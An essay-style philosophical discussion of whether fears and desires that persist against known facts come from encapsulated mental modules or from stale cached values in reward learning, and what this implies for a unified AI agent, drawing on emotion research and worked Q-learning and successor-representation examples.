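# Do desires that persist against known facts come from modular minds, and would a unified AI lack them?

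## What it means for a desire to persist against known facts

Someone is afraid of Fido, the neighbour's dog, whenever the dog approaches, even though they know that he is harmless and sincerely say so. This is a stock example in the philosophy of emotion. Majeed's *The "Puzzle" of Emotional Plasticity* adds the examples of a person who is jealous when their partner has a conversation they know to be innocent, and a person who dreads meeting the dean despite knowing that no reprimand is coming. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson gave such emotions their usual name and definition in a chapter of Anthony Hatzimoysis's collection *Philosophy and the Emotions* (2003). They call an emotion recalcitrant when it "exists despite the agent's making a judgment that is in tension with ...".

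One explanation of such cases is that the human mind consists of parts that do not share all their information, so the part that produces the fear cannot use what the person knows about the dog. If so, an artificial agent that reasoned as one system might have no fears or cravings of this kind, and new knowledge would change what it wanted. A rival explanation is that learning from reward leaves behind values and habits that go out of date when the facts change, whether or not the learner has separate parts. A third view is that unity would not affect the things an agent wants for their own sake.

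All of this assumes that the conflict in the Fido case is real, which some philosophers have doubted. According to an older theory, judgmentalism, an emotion contains a judgement, so fearing flying is in part believing that flying is dangerous. A fearful flyer who says that planes are safe would then hold two contradictory beliefs. D'Arms and Jacobson reply that fearful flyers don't otherwise behave as if they believed in the danger. They don't worry when their friends fly, they don't buy insurance when they have to fly themselves, and when someone points this out, they tend to say that they can't help being afraid. D'Arms and Jacobson do allow one exception. Some people fear the panic attack that the flight will bring on, and since the attack may well come, their fear doesn't conflict with anything they know. So an observer has to find out what a motive is about before calling it recalcitrant.

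Whether an emotion counts as recalcitrant also depends on whether it persists. A post on the philosophy blog iCog describes a traveller who feels a stab of fear at take-off and loses it on noticing that it makes no sense. That fear hardly counts as recalcitrant, but it would if the traveller kept thinking "I know this is safe" and stayed frightened. An emotion isn't recalcitrant merely because it has no judgement behind it. Majeed points out in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions* that fear can arise before a person has formed any view of the thing, and then there is nothing for it to conflict with.

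Desires can also persist against known facts. In *A Puzzle for Evaluation Theories of Desire*, Grzankowski describes a person whose new love interest disappears for stretches of time, sends ambiguous messages and is manipulative, almost to the point of abuse. The person sees all this and judges that there is no good at all in another meeting, but still waits by the phone hoping for one.

The condition "no good whatever" excludes many ordinary desires. Someone can believe that it is Monday and wish that it were not, because a desire does not conflict with a belief merely because the world is not as the agent would like it. People also often want things that have some good in them and more bad. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes and knows that they will shorten her life wants something that other considerations outweigh, which is not puzzling by Grzankowski's standard. Burdman's *Recalcitrant Desires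 in Addiction* (2024) uses a looser standard, which counts her desire as recalcitrant if years of believing that smoking is bad for her do nothing to weaken it. The stricter standard is safer for comparing different kinds of agent, since any agent with several goals will want some things that it has better reason to forgo. In the clearest cases, the known fact takes away the whole point of the motive.

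Whether an artificial agent can have desires depends on what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) says the most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act. In a more careful version of that theory, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about. A machine could meet that condition. Galen Strawson defends a view on which desire requires consciousness, so a machine would have to be conscious to meet his. The careful version is meant to exclude tics, since a person who tends to stutter does not thereby desire to stutter. But a habit that continues after the agent has stopped expecting anything from it looks rather like a tic, so the careful version leaves it out too. Such habits are central to the dispute about reward learning, so a wider term is useful. A recalcitrant motivation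 is a desire, fear or other motive that persists although the agent knows facts that count against it.

### Three cases that look alike

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle, and Williams says he acts rationally relative to his false belief. As long as he doesn't know about the petrol, nothing is wrong with how his mind is working. His problem is ignorance, which telling him what is in the bottle would fix.

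The man's desire would be recalcitrant if he had smelt the petrol, believed that it was petrol and had no wish to poison himself, but still felt drawn to pour himself a glass. Telling him more would not help, because he would already have the information.

Or suppose that he puts the bottle down at once but still wants gin. His desire would be recalcitrant if he were still drawn to the bottle despite knowing about the petrol, but he isn't being stubborn in wanting gin, because the petrol counts only against drinking from this bottle. Drinking from the bottle was an instrumental goal, meaning that he wanted to do it because he expected it to bring about something else. If he wants gin for its own sake, gin is a final goal, and news about the bottle can change only how he goes about getting it. If he wants gin to calm his nerves, gin is an instrumental goal too, and evidence that it makes him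 more anxious would bear on his desire for it.

David Hume's account of reason and the passions allows for the ignorant man and the man who goes on wanting gin, but not for the man who is drawn to petrol. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (Hume Texts Online), Hume calls a passion unreasonable only when it rests on the false supposition that something exists, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, the understanding can neither justify the passion nor condemn it. Hume thought that once a person sees the mistake, the passions give way to reason immediately, "without any opposition". D'Arms and Jacobson quote the line and call it an exaggeration, which seems fair given the case of Fido.

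Still, it exaggerates something true. People who sincerely deny that they are in danger are usually not afraid. Desires usually change with beliefs too, though more slowly. In one of Burdman's examples, Emilio loved hunting with his father as a boy, came to believe at college that hunting was wrong, and after a while no longer felt drawn to it. In another, Ann longs to go to a heavy metal concert, goes to several, has a bad time at each, and can be expected to lose interest. These cases are invented, but they show how desires ordinarily respond to beliefs and experience, and recalcitrance needs explaining because it departs from this pattern.

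In real cases it can be hard to tell ignorance from recalcitrance. Burdman's main example comes from Buenos Aires, where in February 2022 nearly a hundred people used cocaine that contained traces of an extremely potent opioid. Twenty-four died and seventy more went into hospital in critical condition. Three of those who recovered were back in hospital the day after they left, because they had used what remained of the same batch. They may have known the danger and wanted the drug anyway, but Burdman lists other possibilities. They may never have formed the belief that the drug was so dangerous, since denial is common in addiction. They may have believed it at one hour and doubted it at the next, or have given too much weight to the chance that nothing would happen this time. In a conversation that the police recorded, someone who had just heard that two acquaintances were in hospital still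 asked for a share and expected to be fine. Burdman leaves these explanations open, and nobody has published enough about the three people to decide between them. Smokers who have a smoking-related illness, attribute it to smoking and still want cigarettes are better evidence of recalcitrance, because there is less doubt about what they know.

The same difficulty will arise with any agent, human or not. To show that a motive is recalcitrant, an observer needs evidence that the agent has the information and uses it elsewhere, as the fearful flyer does when deciding not to buy insurance. The observer also needs evidence that the information is relevant to what the agent actually wants.

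Recalcitrance also comes in degrees, and whether a fear responds to what a person knows can depend on the period considered. Majeed distinguishes a mental system that cannot use other knowledge while it is operating from one that stays closed to such knowledge throughout a person's development. Someone who fears Fido may be unable to do anything about the fear today but may lose it over months of therapy.

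### Modules and unified reasoners

The modern form of the idea that a mind might have parts closed off from one another comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A module is a part of a mind that does one job with its own inputs and stored information. In 1983 Fodor listed nine marks of modules, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter, but he did not insist that every module have all nine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), the mark he treated as more or less essential was informational encapsulation, which is a part's inability to use what the rest of the mind knows. For example, Fodor's parser, the system that works out the structure of a heard sentence, can use only the incoming sounds and its own stored grammar.

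His favourite evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and is entirely convinced that they are equal. The visual system evidently makes no use of the measurement.

Adults in Western societies are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults elsewhere, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability of the Visual Input System*, argue from such findings that experience shapes how people see the figure, though apparently only during a critical period while they are growing up. They concede that none of this shows that an adult's knowledge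 can change how the lines look at the time. The findings therefore don't count against encapsulation at the moment of looking, which is the kind the comparison with Fido depends on.

The comparison with illusions helps explain how a desire can persist against what a person knows, but not why such a desire is a problem. As Grzankowski observes, a person who sees a straight stick as bent in water, while knowing that it is straight, is not being irrational. But a person who wants to see the manipulative love interest, while judging that there is no good in it, is in some way inconsistent.

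Some people who call the mind modular don't mean that its parts are encapsulated. Peter Carruthers, who holds that reasoning and planning are modular too, dropped Fodor's requirement of encapsulation, and some evolutionary psychologists use "module" for any mechanism specialised for some function. A mind could be modular in that loose sense even if its modules had free access to one another's information, and then its modularity would not explain anything about Fido.

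The opposite of an encapsulated system is a unified reasoner, an agent in which any piece of knowledge can affect any belief, evaluation or choice it bears on. Fodor thought people come close to this when forming beliefs. He called that process isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to anything else. In his example, "our botany constrains our astronomy" if someone can find the connection. But the person who fears Fido knows the dog is harmless and has adjusted every relevant belief, yet is still afraid. An agent could therefore have unified beliefs but divided desires, so the definition has to cover evaluation and choice as well.

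### Three questions in one

Knowledge can go unused because of encapsulation, but also because of model-free learning, in which an agent learns from experienced reward how good actions are without representing what they lead to. The agent stores these estimates, called cached values, and they change only when further learning updates them. In model-based planning, an agent chooses by working out what each action would lead to and what that is worth now. A planner that learns that a cupboard is empty has no reason to keep opening it, and can work this out without repeated disappointments.

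Whether a unified AI would lack recalcitrant desires depends on the answers to three questions. One is what makes people's fears and desires persist against known facts. The cause might be encapsulated modules, cached values, or both, and it may differ between a fear of dogs and a craving for nicotine.

Whether an artificial agent would share the same cause is a further question. If the cause is a set of modules that humans inherited from their ancestors, an engineer might leave them out. If the cause is learning from reward, an agent trained by reward could acquire desires that persist against known facts, even if nobody designed it with separate parts.

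If someone did remove the cause, facts should then change the agent's instrumental goals, since those depend on beliefs about what leads to what. But the man who wants gin for its own sake made no mistake that knowledge could correct. Similarly, an agent might drop each plan as soon as it learned the plan would fail, yet keep the same final goals.

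## The argument that persistence comes from separate parts of the human mind

Different philosophers have defended different steps of the argument that encapsulation causes desires to persist against known facts, and that a unified AI would therefore lack such desires. None of them seems to have published the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Human fears and desires persist against known facts because encapsulated subsystems produce them.
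2. Evolution and early learning shaped these subsystems separately from general reasoning.
3. A unified reasoner has no such subsystems.
4. So a unified reasoner's motives would respond to what it knew.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths holds that at least a handful of emotions can persist against a person's beliefs because they come from encapsulated mental systems, which those beliefs can't alter. He thinks evolution built the core of these systems. Ronald de Sousa, another philosopher of emotion, adds a role for childhood. The claim that a unified reasoner would lack such persistent states has no particular advocate. It needs little defense because it follows almost directly from the meaning of "unified reasoner", but it leaves open whether anyone could build one.

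The conclusion that a unified AI would lack these desires follows only if encapsulation, the isolation of a module from what the rest of the mind knows, is the only thing that makes motives persist. A unified AI could still have such desires if there is another cause. The main candidate is cached values, which are stored estimates of how good an action is that aren't automatically recalculated when the agent learns new facts.

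The claim about evolution is meant to show that engineers could leave the subsystems out. But if any mind with a lot of knowledge and little time needs some encapsulation, engineers may have to build it in.

### Why fear might be encapsulated

Fodor applied his idea of encapsulation to perception, language and the control of movement. Fear of Fido is quick and automatic in much the same way. Fodor saw a benefit in ignoring information, writing that "speed is purchased for input systems by permitting them to ignore lots of facts" (quoted in Majeed's *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*). A hiker about to step on a snake is better off jumping than stopping to recall what they know about the local snakes.

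De Sousa gave a more ambitious reason in 1987. He started from the frame problem, a problem in artificial intelligence that philosophers later broadened. A person deciding what to do knows an enormous number of things and could draw any number of inferences from them, but almost none of this matters to the decision. The person would have to retrieve each piece of information to find out whether it matters, and nobody has time to check everything. De Sousa's answer was that emotions make a few features of the situation stand out, so the person considers only those. Someone facing a mugger, for example, thinks about whether to run or hand over the wallet, and about little else. Emotions exist, he wrote, "to supply the insufficiency of reason by imitating the encapsulation of perceptual modes". As the word "imitating" indicates, he claimed only that emotions work like modules for a while, not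 that they are modules.

Griffiths gave a more detailed account of the mechanism, in which some emotions are affect programs, or coordinated sets of changes in the face, muscles and nervous system. He listed surprise, fear, anger, disgust, sadness and joy. A fast, automatic appraisal can set off one of these programs, while a separate process forms the person's judgements. If only the fast appraisal classes Fido as a danger, the person trembles while sincerely denying that there is anything to fear. Griffiths thought one advantage of his theory was that it turns a philosophers' paradox into "a practical subject for psychological investigation".

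The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux described two brain circuits that would fit this argument. One runs directly from the thalamus, which relays incoming signals, to the amygdala, a small structure involved in learning about threats. This route bypasses the cortex and is fast but crude. The other reaches the amygdala through the cortex, which is slower but allows a more detailed evaluation.

SP, a patient with damage to her amygdala, shows the reverse of the fear of Fido. Experimenters repeatedly showed her a blue square and followed it with a mild shock. She learned that the square meant a shock and said so, but her skin never sweated in response to the square, as other people's did, even though she responded normally to the shock itself. So knowledge of a threat and the body's response to it can each occur without the other, as we would expect if different systems produced them.

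All this concerns fear, but the argument about AI concerns motives in general. Griffiths classed jealousy with the higher cognitive emotions, which a person's beliefs can affect. Yet jealousy over a conversation one knows to be innocent is a textbook case of recalcitrance. The longing to see a manipulative love interest is not among his affect programs either. His theory therefore does not explain some of the cases the argument has to cover.

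### The step to AI

The inference from people to AI most closely resembles a dispute about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is its best-known defender. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the practical version of the thesis because he thinks accepting it would require people to stop regarding education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. He concedes that an AI might master human moral philosophy without ever using it to question an order to make paperclips, but he denies that this is obvious.

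Moral realists, who believe that some things are objectively worth pursuing, can turn Aaronson's doubt into an argument. A superintelligent agent would reason well in general, not only about how to get what it already wanted. It would work out mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch, so it should be able to work out moral truths too. It would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips are not. Many people fail to do what they see they ought to do, but a fully rational agent would not have this weakness of will, so it would stop making paperclips.

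The end of that argument assumes something very like a unified reasoner, since a conclusion in moral philosophy has to be able to change what the agent wants. Bostrom objects that an agent might have standing desires so strong that they override everything else, however intelligent it is. The realists give two answers. First, engineers do not write desires into an AI. They train it by reinforcement learning and get whatever the training produces, and if they ever learned to write values in directly, they could write in good ones. Second, reflection can defeat a built-in desire. People have reasoned their way past disgust and other evolved reactions, and the realists argue that an agent with a powerful drive to make paperclips would likewise recognise, once it had felt pleasure, that pleasure was the better thing to bring about.

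The answer about training is weak, because the fear of Fido persists even though nobody wrote it into anyone's head. The answer about reflection conflates ceasing to condemn a practice with ceasing to feel disgust at it. A person who concludes that some disgusting practice is harmless may stop condemning it and still feel sick at the sight of it. Reflection has then changed the judgement but left a recalcitrant emotion behind. The realists could reply that the remaining disgust comes from an encapsulated system that an AI need not have, but their case would then depend on the claim that encapsulation is what makes human motives persist.

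Realists also often cite an example of Derek Parfit's, though it supports their argument less than it seems to. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. They argue that a fully rational agent would drop this preference. But Parfit stipulates that the man has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a convention of the calendar. If he is irrational, it isn't because part of his mind lacks information that the rest has, so unifying his mind would not help him.

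The reconstructed argument is more modest and doesn't depend on moral realism. Its conclusion is only that what an agent knows about dogs, planes and bottles would affect the motives those facts are relevant to.

### Modules that learn

The philosopher Karen Jones argued in 2006 that encapsulated emotions would be of little use to people now. A system that evolved for the dangers of the Pleistocene might respond quickly to snakes, but modern social life requires subtler responses. For example, a whiff of perfume or a partner's late return triggers jealousy only when the person takes it as a sign of infidelity. Emotions therefore seemed unable to be both quick and smart.

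Majeed, in *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?*, replies that an encapsulated system can still learn. It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind, but its own store can grow. Majeed borrows an example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, in which the system that interprets speech may use only the vocabulary it holds at that moment, although that vocabulary has been growing for years. A fear system might similarly come to respond to sirens, oncoming cars or a late-night ringtone. Griffiths had already accepted that learning plays this role. He thought that the structure of the responses was innate and that people mostly learn what triggers them, and he allowed that an affect program might even be entirely learnt.

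If Majeed is right, the subsystems behind recalcitrant fears did not develop in isolation from the rest of life. De Sousa thought that children learn which emotions fit which situations from "paradigm scenarios", which their culture later reinforces. So these subsystems can be separate from general reasoning only in how they work at any one moment, not in how they developed.

Encapsulation is enough to explain why someone is afraid of Fido on the day they find out he is gentle. Majeed accepts that encapsulated systems cannot handle anything really new to them, and the fact about Fido is new to the fear system even if the person has understood it perfectly. But encapsulation doesn't explain why someone might still be afraid after passing Fido every morning for a year, because a system that could learn would have had hundreds of chances to do so. A defender of the modular view has to add that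 the system learns slowly, or learns danger more readily than safety, and then much of the explanation is about how the system learns.

De Sousa's solution to the frame problem suggests that engineers would need encapsulation, because an AI with a vast store of knowledge would have just as much to ignore as a person has. Majeed thinks de Sousa overstated this need. Because emotions feel good or bad, they make some options attractive and others repellent, which can narrow a person's choices even when their beliefs influence the emotion. Encapsulation reduces the processing required and stops other knowledge from overriding the result, but it is seldom essential, even under time pressure.

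Majeed uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of an imaginary robot that spends the last moments before a bomb goes off considering everything it knows. The robot needs a way to stop thinking, but it also needs what it knows about the exits, so a reflex that couldn't use that knowledge would serve it badly.

An AI would therefore need a way to leave most of its knowledge unused at any given time, but it would not need a part that knowledge cannot correct. Reminding an agent of the relevant fact would distinguish the two cases. If the agent had merely failed to retrieve the fact that Fido is harmless, the reminder would calm it. People with a recalcitrant fear tend to say they already know the fact, yet they remain afraid.

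### Experiments on fear and information

Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps taught people to fear a face in three ways (recounted in Schulz and Scheuber, 2026, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*). One group received a shock after seeing the face, another watched someone else get a shock after the face appeared, and a third was only told that the face predicted a shock. When the face was clearly visible, all three groups responded alike, as measured by skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. When the experimenters then showed the face too briefly for anyone to see it consciously, only the people who had felt or watched the shock still responded.

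This is good evidence for a process that verbal information does not reach, at least in that experiment, but it is weaker evidence about Fido. The frightened neighbour can see the dog, and in the experiment people were equally frightened by a face they could see, however they had learned about it. Also, Olsson and Phelps tested whether information can start a fear, whereas the puzzle about Fido is why information fails to stop one.

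Psychologists also disagree about whether people respond to things they cannot consciously see. *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, a study of electrical activity in the brain, describes earlier results as inconsistent and repeats a complaint that some experimenters did too little to check what their participants had seen. In *Target meta-awareness is a necessary condition for physiological responses*, Tsikandilakis, Chapman and Peirce conclude from measurements of skin conductance and heart rate that people respond to a briefly flashed emotional face only if they are aware of it. Some of Olsson and Phelps's participants may have glimpsed the face, but that alone wouldn't explain why the groups differed, because the people who had only heard about the shocks had the same chance of glimpsing it.

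Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, studied a situation closer to the case of Fido. They showed people two images and followed one with a mild shock on 30 per cent of its appearances. Three times, they switched which image was paired with the shock. One group was told about each switch as it happened, and the other had to learn of it from the shocks. The main analysis covered the 20 people in each group who had clearly learned the original pairing.

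The people who heard about a switch immediately began to sweat more at the newly dangerous image and less at the old one, before any shock had confirmed the news. Atlas and colleagues measured the effect with a standard model of learning, in which each shock, or absence of one, moves a person's expectation a small step towards what just happened. They added a number for how far the expectations attached to the two images swap when the person hears about a switch, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete swap. The best fit was 0.94 for the informed group as a whole and 0 for the uninformed group. When the researchers fitted the model to each person separately, the informed group averaged 0.69, but the effect of the announcement varied a good deal from person to person.

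Activity in the amygdala, however, followed the shocks in much the same way in both groups and did not change with the announcements, although activity in two other regions involved in learning did. The amygdala was therefore doing roughly what an encapsulated fear system should do, while people's sweating followed what they knew. A later experiment with painful heat, *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain*, again found no clear sign that instructions themselves affect the amygdala, but its design made it hard to isolate the response to the warning cue, so it was not a close test of the earlier result.

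People in the laboratory believed the experimenters, and their bodies responded accordingly. But a session lasts only an hour or so and the fear may come back, so the result may leave more room for recalcitrant fear than it seems to. Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, studied people whose fear was fading because the shocks had stopped. Instructions beforehand made the fear fade faster, as measured by skin conductance and startle. Removing the electrode that delivered the shocks reduced startle slightly more. A day later, the instructions made hardly any difference to how much fear returned. The information seems to have suppressed the fear during the session without removing whatever had produced it. A sealed module could cause this, but so could a stored estimate of danger that only further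 experience changes.

The object of the fear may matter too. Some experimenters have found that conditioned fear of snakes and spiders persists even after the electrode is removed and people are told that the shocks are over, while conditioned fear of angry faces does not. That would fit a module that evolved to respond to ancient dangers. Such a module should also make people learn to fear snakes more readily than wallabies, but *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* reports that people learned to fear both equally well when shocks were paired with pictures they could not consciously see.

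### If encapsulation comes in degrees

Explaining these experiments doesn't require a process that knowledge can never influence. *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions*, the iCog post about the frightened air traveller, accordingly describes an emotion as recalcitrant only to the extent that the person's relevant beliefs cannot affect it.

Put like that, the claim is nearly empty. If calling a fear closed to belief just means that beliefs fail to change it, the label describes the fear's persistence without explaining it. The claim needs another way to tell which emotions are closed. The post takes one from a 2012 experiment by Kateri McRae and colleagues, which compared emotions people have in response to something they perceive with emotions that arise from thinking about an event. Reappraisal, which means deliberately thinking about the situation differently, worked better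 on the emotions that came from thinking. So knowing how an emotion arose helps predict how well reasoning will subdue it.

The graded claim supports a graded conclusion about AI. Other causes aside, the more freely an agent's knowledge could affect its evaluations, the fewer recalcitrant motives it should have and the sooner it should lose them. This is much weaker than saying it would have none. An engineer who had left out anything resembling a fear module would still have to measure how far the agent's knowledge affected what it wanted.

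### Stubborn beliefs

In *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, Pendoley (2023) argues that recalcitrant emotions are poor evidence of encapsulation, partly because most emotions aren't recalcitrant. A student who is afraid because she believes she has failed a crucial exam is relieved when she learns that she has passed. A man who is angry because he thinks someone has stolen his car usually calms down when he finds it. If emotions in general were closed to belief, as visual illusions seem to be, these people's feelings would not change with their beliefs.

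Griffiths can reply to this, because he thinks ordinary reasoning can also trigger an affect program. The student's fear might have come from her reasoning about the exam, and the fear of Fido from the fast appraisal. McRae's results fit that division fairly well. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer claim that emotions in general come from encapsulated systems, and must say in advance which ones do.

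Pendoley's other, more damaging point is that beliefs can be stubborn too, even though they are supposed to belong to the part of the mind where everything a person knows is available. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started. A correction, which some people read straight away and others only after the last report, said that neither had been there. Pendoley reports that over 90 per cent remembered the correction and said they accepted it, yet 90 per cent still used the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. Nobody had a personal stake in the warehouse, so it is hard to attribute the result to emotion.

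However, the participants may not have noticed the conflict, whereas someone who fears Fido usually does. Pendoley therefore turns to an older experiment by Daniel Batson, in which people read a made-up article reporting proof that the writers of the New Testament knew Jesus was not the son of God. Some readers who believed that Jesus was the son of God said they accepted the article, yet their belief in his divinity grew stronger. Pendoley reads this as a recalcitrant belief because they reported both views within a short time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some later studies have failed to find that contrary evidence strengthens beliefs, as Pendoley acknowledges, and a believer might tell an experimenter that an article was true without having taken in what it implied. The warehouse result does not depend on that effect and is better evidence.

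Pendoley also points out that some mixed states of mind are reasonable. Suppose someone has just checked that the stove is off. They have good reason to believe that it is, but they have checked before and been wrong, so they also have some reason to worry. A unified reasoner that weighed the same evidence would also keep some of the worry. That worry would not be a recalcitrant motive, because nothing the reasoner knew would rule out the danger.

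The warehouse readers are different, since they accepted the correction and still reasoned from the mistake. If ordinary belief can go wrong this way, a separation between emotion and belief cannot fully explain why people fail to use what they know. Either belief is also divided, or something other than a division is responsible. A defender of the argument could accept that belief is divided and say that a unified reasoner's beliefs would not be. The argument would survive, but a unified reasoner would be much harder to build, because leaving out the mechanisms that produce fear would not be enough.

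Keeping all beliefs in a single store would not guarantee that the relevant ones are brought together. In *The Real Trouble with Recalcitrant Emotions*, Grzankowski (2016) discusses Pat, who is afraid of Fido, a toothless and lovable dog. He shows how judgmentalists could explain her fear without accusing her of gross irrationality. Pat might be thinking of Fido in two different ways without realising it, much as someone might admire an author under a pen name and dislike the same person as a neighbour. Grzankowski rejects this explanation because it would mean that people are badly mistaken about their own thoughts on a large scale. It seems strained as an account of Pat, who knows quite well which dog she is afraid of, but it is easier to believe as a possible fault in an artificial agent. An agent with no fear module might store the fact that Fido is gentle and a warning about the dog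 next door without registering that they concern the same dog, and so continue to avoid him.

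## The argument that any learner trained by reward stores values that go out of date

An agent can fail to use what it knows even if it keeps everything in one store and never mistakes one dog for another. Many agents that learn from reward rely on cached values for actions. A cached value stays the same until the agent tries the action again, so it can outlast the reason for it.

Model-free learners store values that go out of date, but not every learner trained by reward does. Agents that also learn where their actions lead have this problem to a lesser degree, and some don't have it at all.

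### A value that outlasts its reason

The standard example of model-free learning is a method called Q-learning, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out alongside its rivals. The agent keeps a table with an entry, Q(s,a), for each action a that it can take in each situation s. The entry estimates how much reward will eventually follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each action, the agent changes one entry:

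Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and s′ is the situation it has just reached. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the largest entry in the table for any action a′ available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 one step away counts as 9. The bracket is the gap between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the agent closes, so with α = 0.1 it closes a tenth.

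The rule uses the table's own estimate for the next situation in place of the rewards that will actually follow, so the agent can learn from every step without waiting for those rewards. But information about a reward reaches the estimates for earlier situations one step at a time, and only when the agent takes the step in question.

Suppose an agent starts in situation s1, where it can take action A or C. Action C earns 5 and ends the episode. Action A earns nothing and leads to s2, where the only action, B, earns 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and enough training, the table contains Q(s2,B) = 10, Q(s1,C) = 5 and Q(s1,A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent correctly takes A.

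Someone now removes the reward for B and repeatedly starts the agent at s2 until Q(s2,B) falls to 0. Then they put the agent back at s1. Its entry for A is still 9, because the agent hasn't taken A since the change. So it takes A again and gets no reward.

That wasted trip lowers the entry for A to 9 + 0.1(0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9) = 8.1. The next five lower it to 7.29, 6.56, 5.90, 5.31 and 4.78. The entry is then below 5, so the agent switches to C after six trips. If it had never practised at s2 and had to learn about B on the same trips, it would need fifteen, because the estimate for A depends on the estimate for s2, which would still be falling. A higher learning rate shortens the delay, and with α = 0.5 the practised agent would need only one trip, but no learning rate would let it switch without making at least one.

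The test for recalcitrance given earlier requires the agent to have the relevant information and use it elsewhere. This agent does so in a modest way. If s2 offered another action that earned even 1, the agent would now take that action and ignore B. Yet at s1 it keeps choosing a route whose only attraction was B. The new fact and the stale value are in the same table, with no barrier between them, but the method has no step in which an agent at s1 looks up what has happened at s2. Looking it up wouldn't help much anyway, because the agent has no record that A leads to s2, and the stored 9 contains no information about B or the reward B used to give.

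The example shows that an engineer can't make a unified reasoner just by leaving out modules. It doesn't refute the claim that a unified reasoner would lack recalcitrant motives, because an agent whose knowledge about B can't affect its choice at s1 isn't a unified reasoner.

The opposite mistake can last much longer. Suppose B used to earn very little, so the entry for A is 2, and the agent then learns at s2 that B now earns 20. Back at s1, it keeps taking C, because 5 is more than 2. Unless it sometimes tries actions that look worse, it never takes A and so never corrects the entry. Similarly, someone who crosses the road whenever Fido appears avoids the harmless meetings that would reduce their fear.

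But simple caching, like the modular view, has trouble explaining a person who walks past Fido every morning for a year and is still afraid. At a learning rate of 0.1, a stored estimate of danger would shrink by nine-tenths after 22 uneventful meetings. Both views therefore need the same kind of further assumption about how people learn danger and safety.

### Learners that know where their actions lead

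A model-based planner, which stores where each action leads, would not make the wasted trip. A leads to s2, where B is the only action, so once the planner learns that B earns nothing, it calculates that A is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0 and takes C the next time it is at s1. This agent also learned from reward, since it found out what B earned by trying it. Whether training by reward leaves stale values behind therefore depends on what the agent stores.

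Carvalho and colleagues explain that planning takes a lot of computation. If an agent evaluates its options by simulating possible futures, the number of simulations it needs grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. Planning has worked very well in games like Go and chess, but Carvalho and colleagues describe its success elsewhere as limited, because a good model of a complicated environment is hard to learn and search. Much of the work in modern reinforcement learning has therefore gone into model-free methods.

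Designers often compromise by having the planner look a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond that. Such a planner would get the example right even if it looked only one step ahead, because the stored value of s2 has already fallen to 0. It would still go wrong if the bad news concerned something far beyond the end of its search.

Another compromise is the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The agent stores predictions of which situations will follow each action, and stores separately what each situation is worth. It combines the two when it needs to choose:

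Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s̃) R(s̃)

Here M(s,a,s̃) is the number of times the agent expects to visit situation s̃ after taking action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. R(s̃) is the reward in s̃, and Σ means adding up the products of M and R for all situations.

The earlier example takes this form if B opens a large box holding 10 units of food and C opens a small box holding 5. The stored prediction linking A to the large box is 0.9, because that box is one step further away, and the prediction linking C to the small box is 1. The values of A and C are then 9 and 5, as before.

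If the agent then finds that the food in the large box has spoiled, it sets the reward for that box to 0. The value of A becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the agent takes C on its next visit to s1. But if the food is fine and someone has rewired B to open an empty box, the agent learns this at s2 and updates only its predictions for s2. Its prediction for A is stored separately and still says that A leads to the food, so the agent still values A at 9. With α = 0.1, it again needs six trips to correct this. In both cases the agent has learned that B no longer leads to a reward, but it uses this right away at s1 only if the food itself has changed.

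A person whose memory worked this way would lose interest in a café as soon as they heard that the food had become terrible. If they heard instead that the café had moved, they might still go to the old address.

The stored predictions are also accurate only if the agent goes on behaving as it used to. If a box that it has always ignored fills with food, it will still predict that it will rarely end up at that box, and so it will undervalue the actions that lead there. Carvalho and colleagues think the resulting estimates are still usually a good first guess, and they add that human learning shows similar behaviour.

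### When the brain relies on stored values

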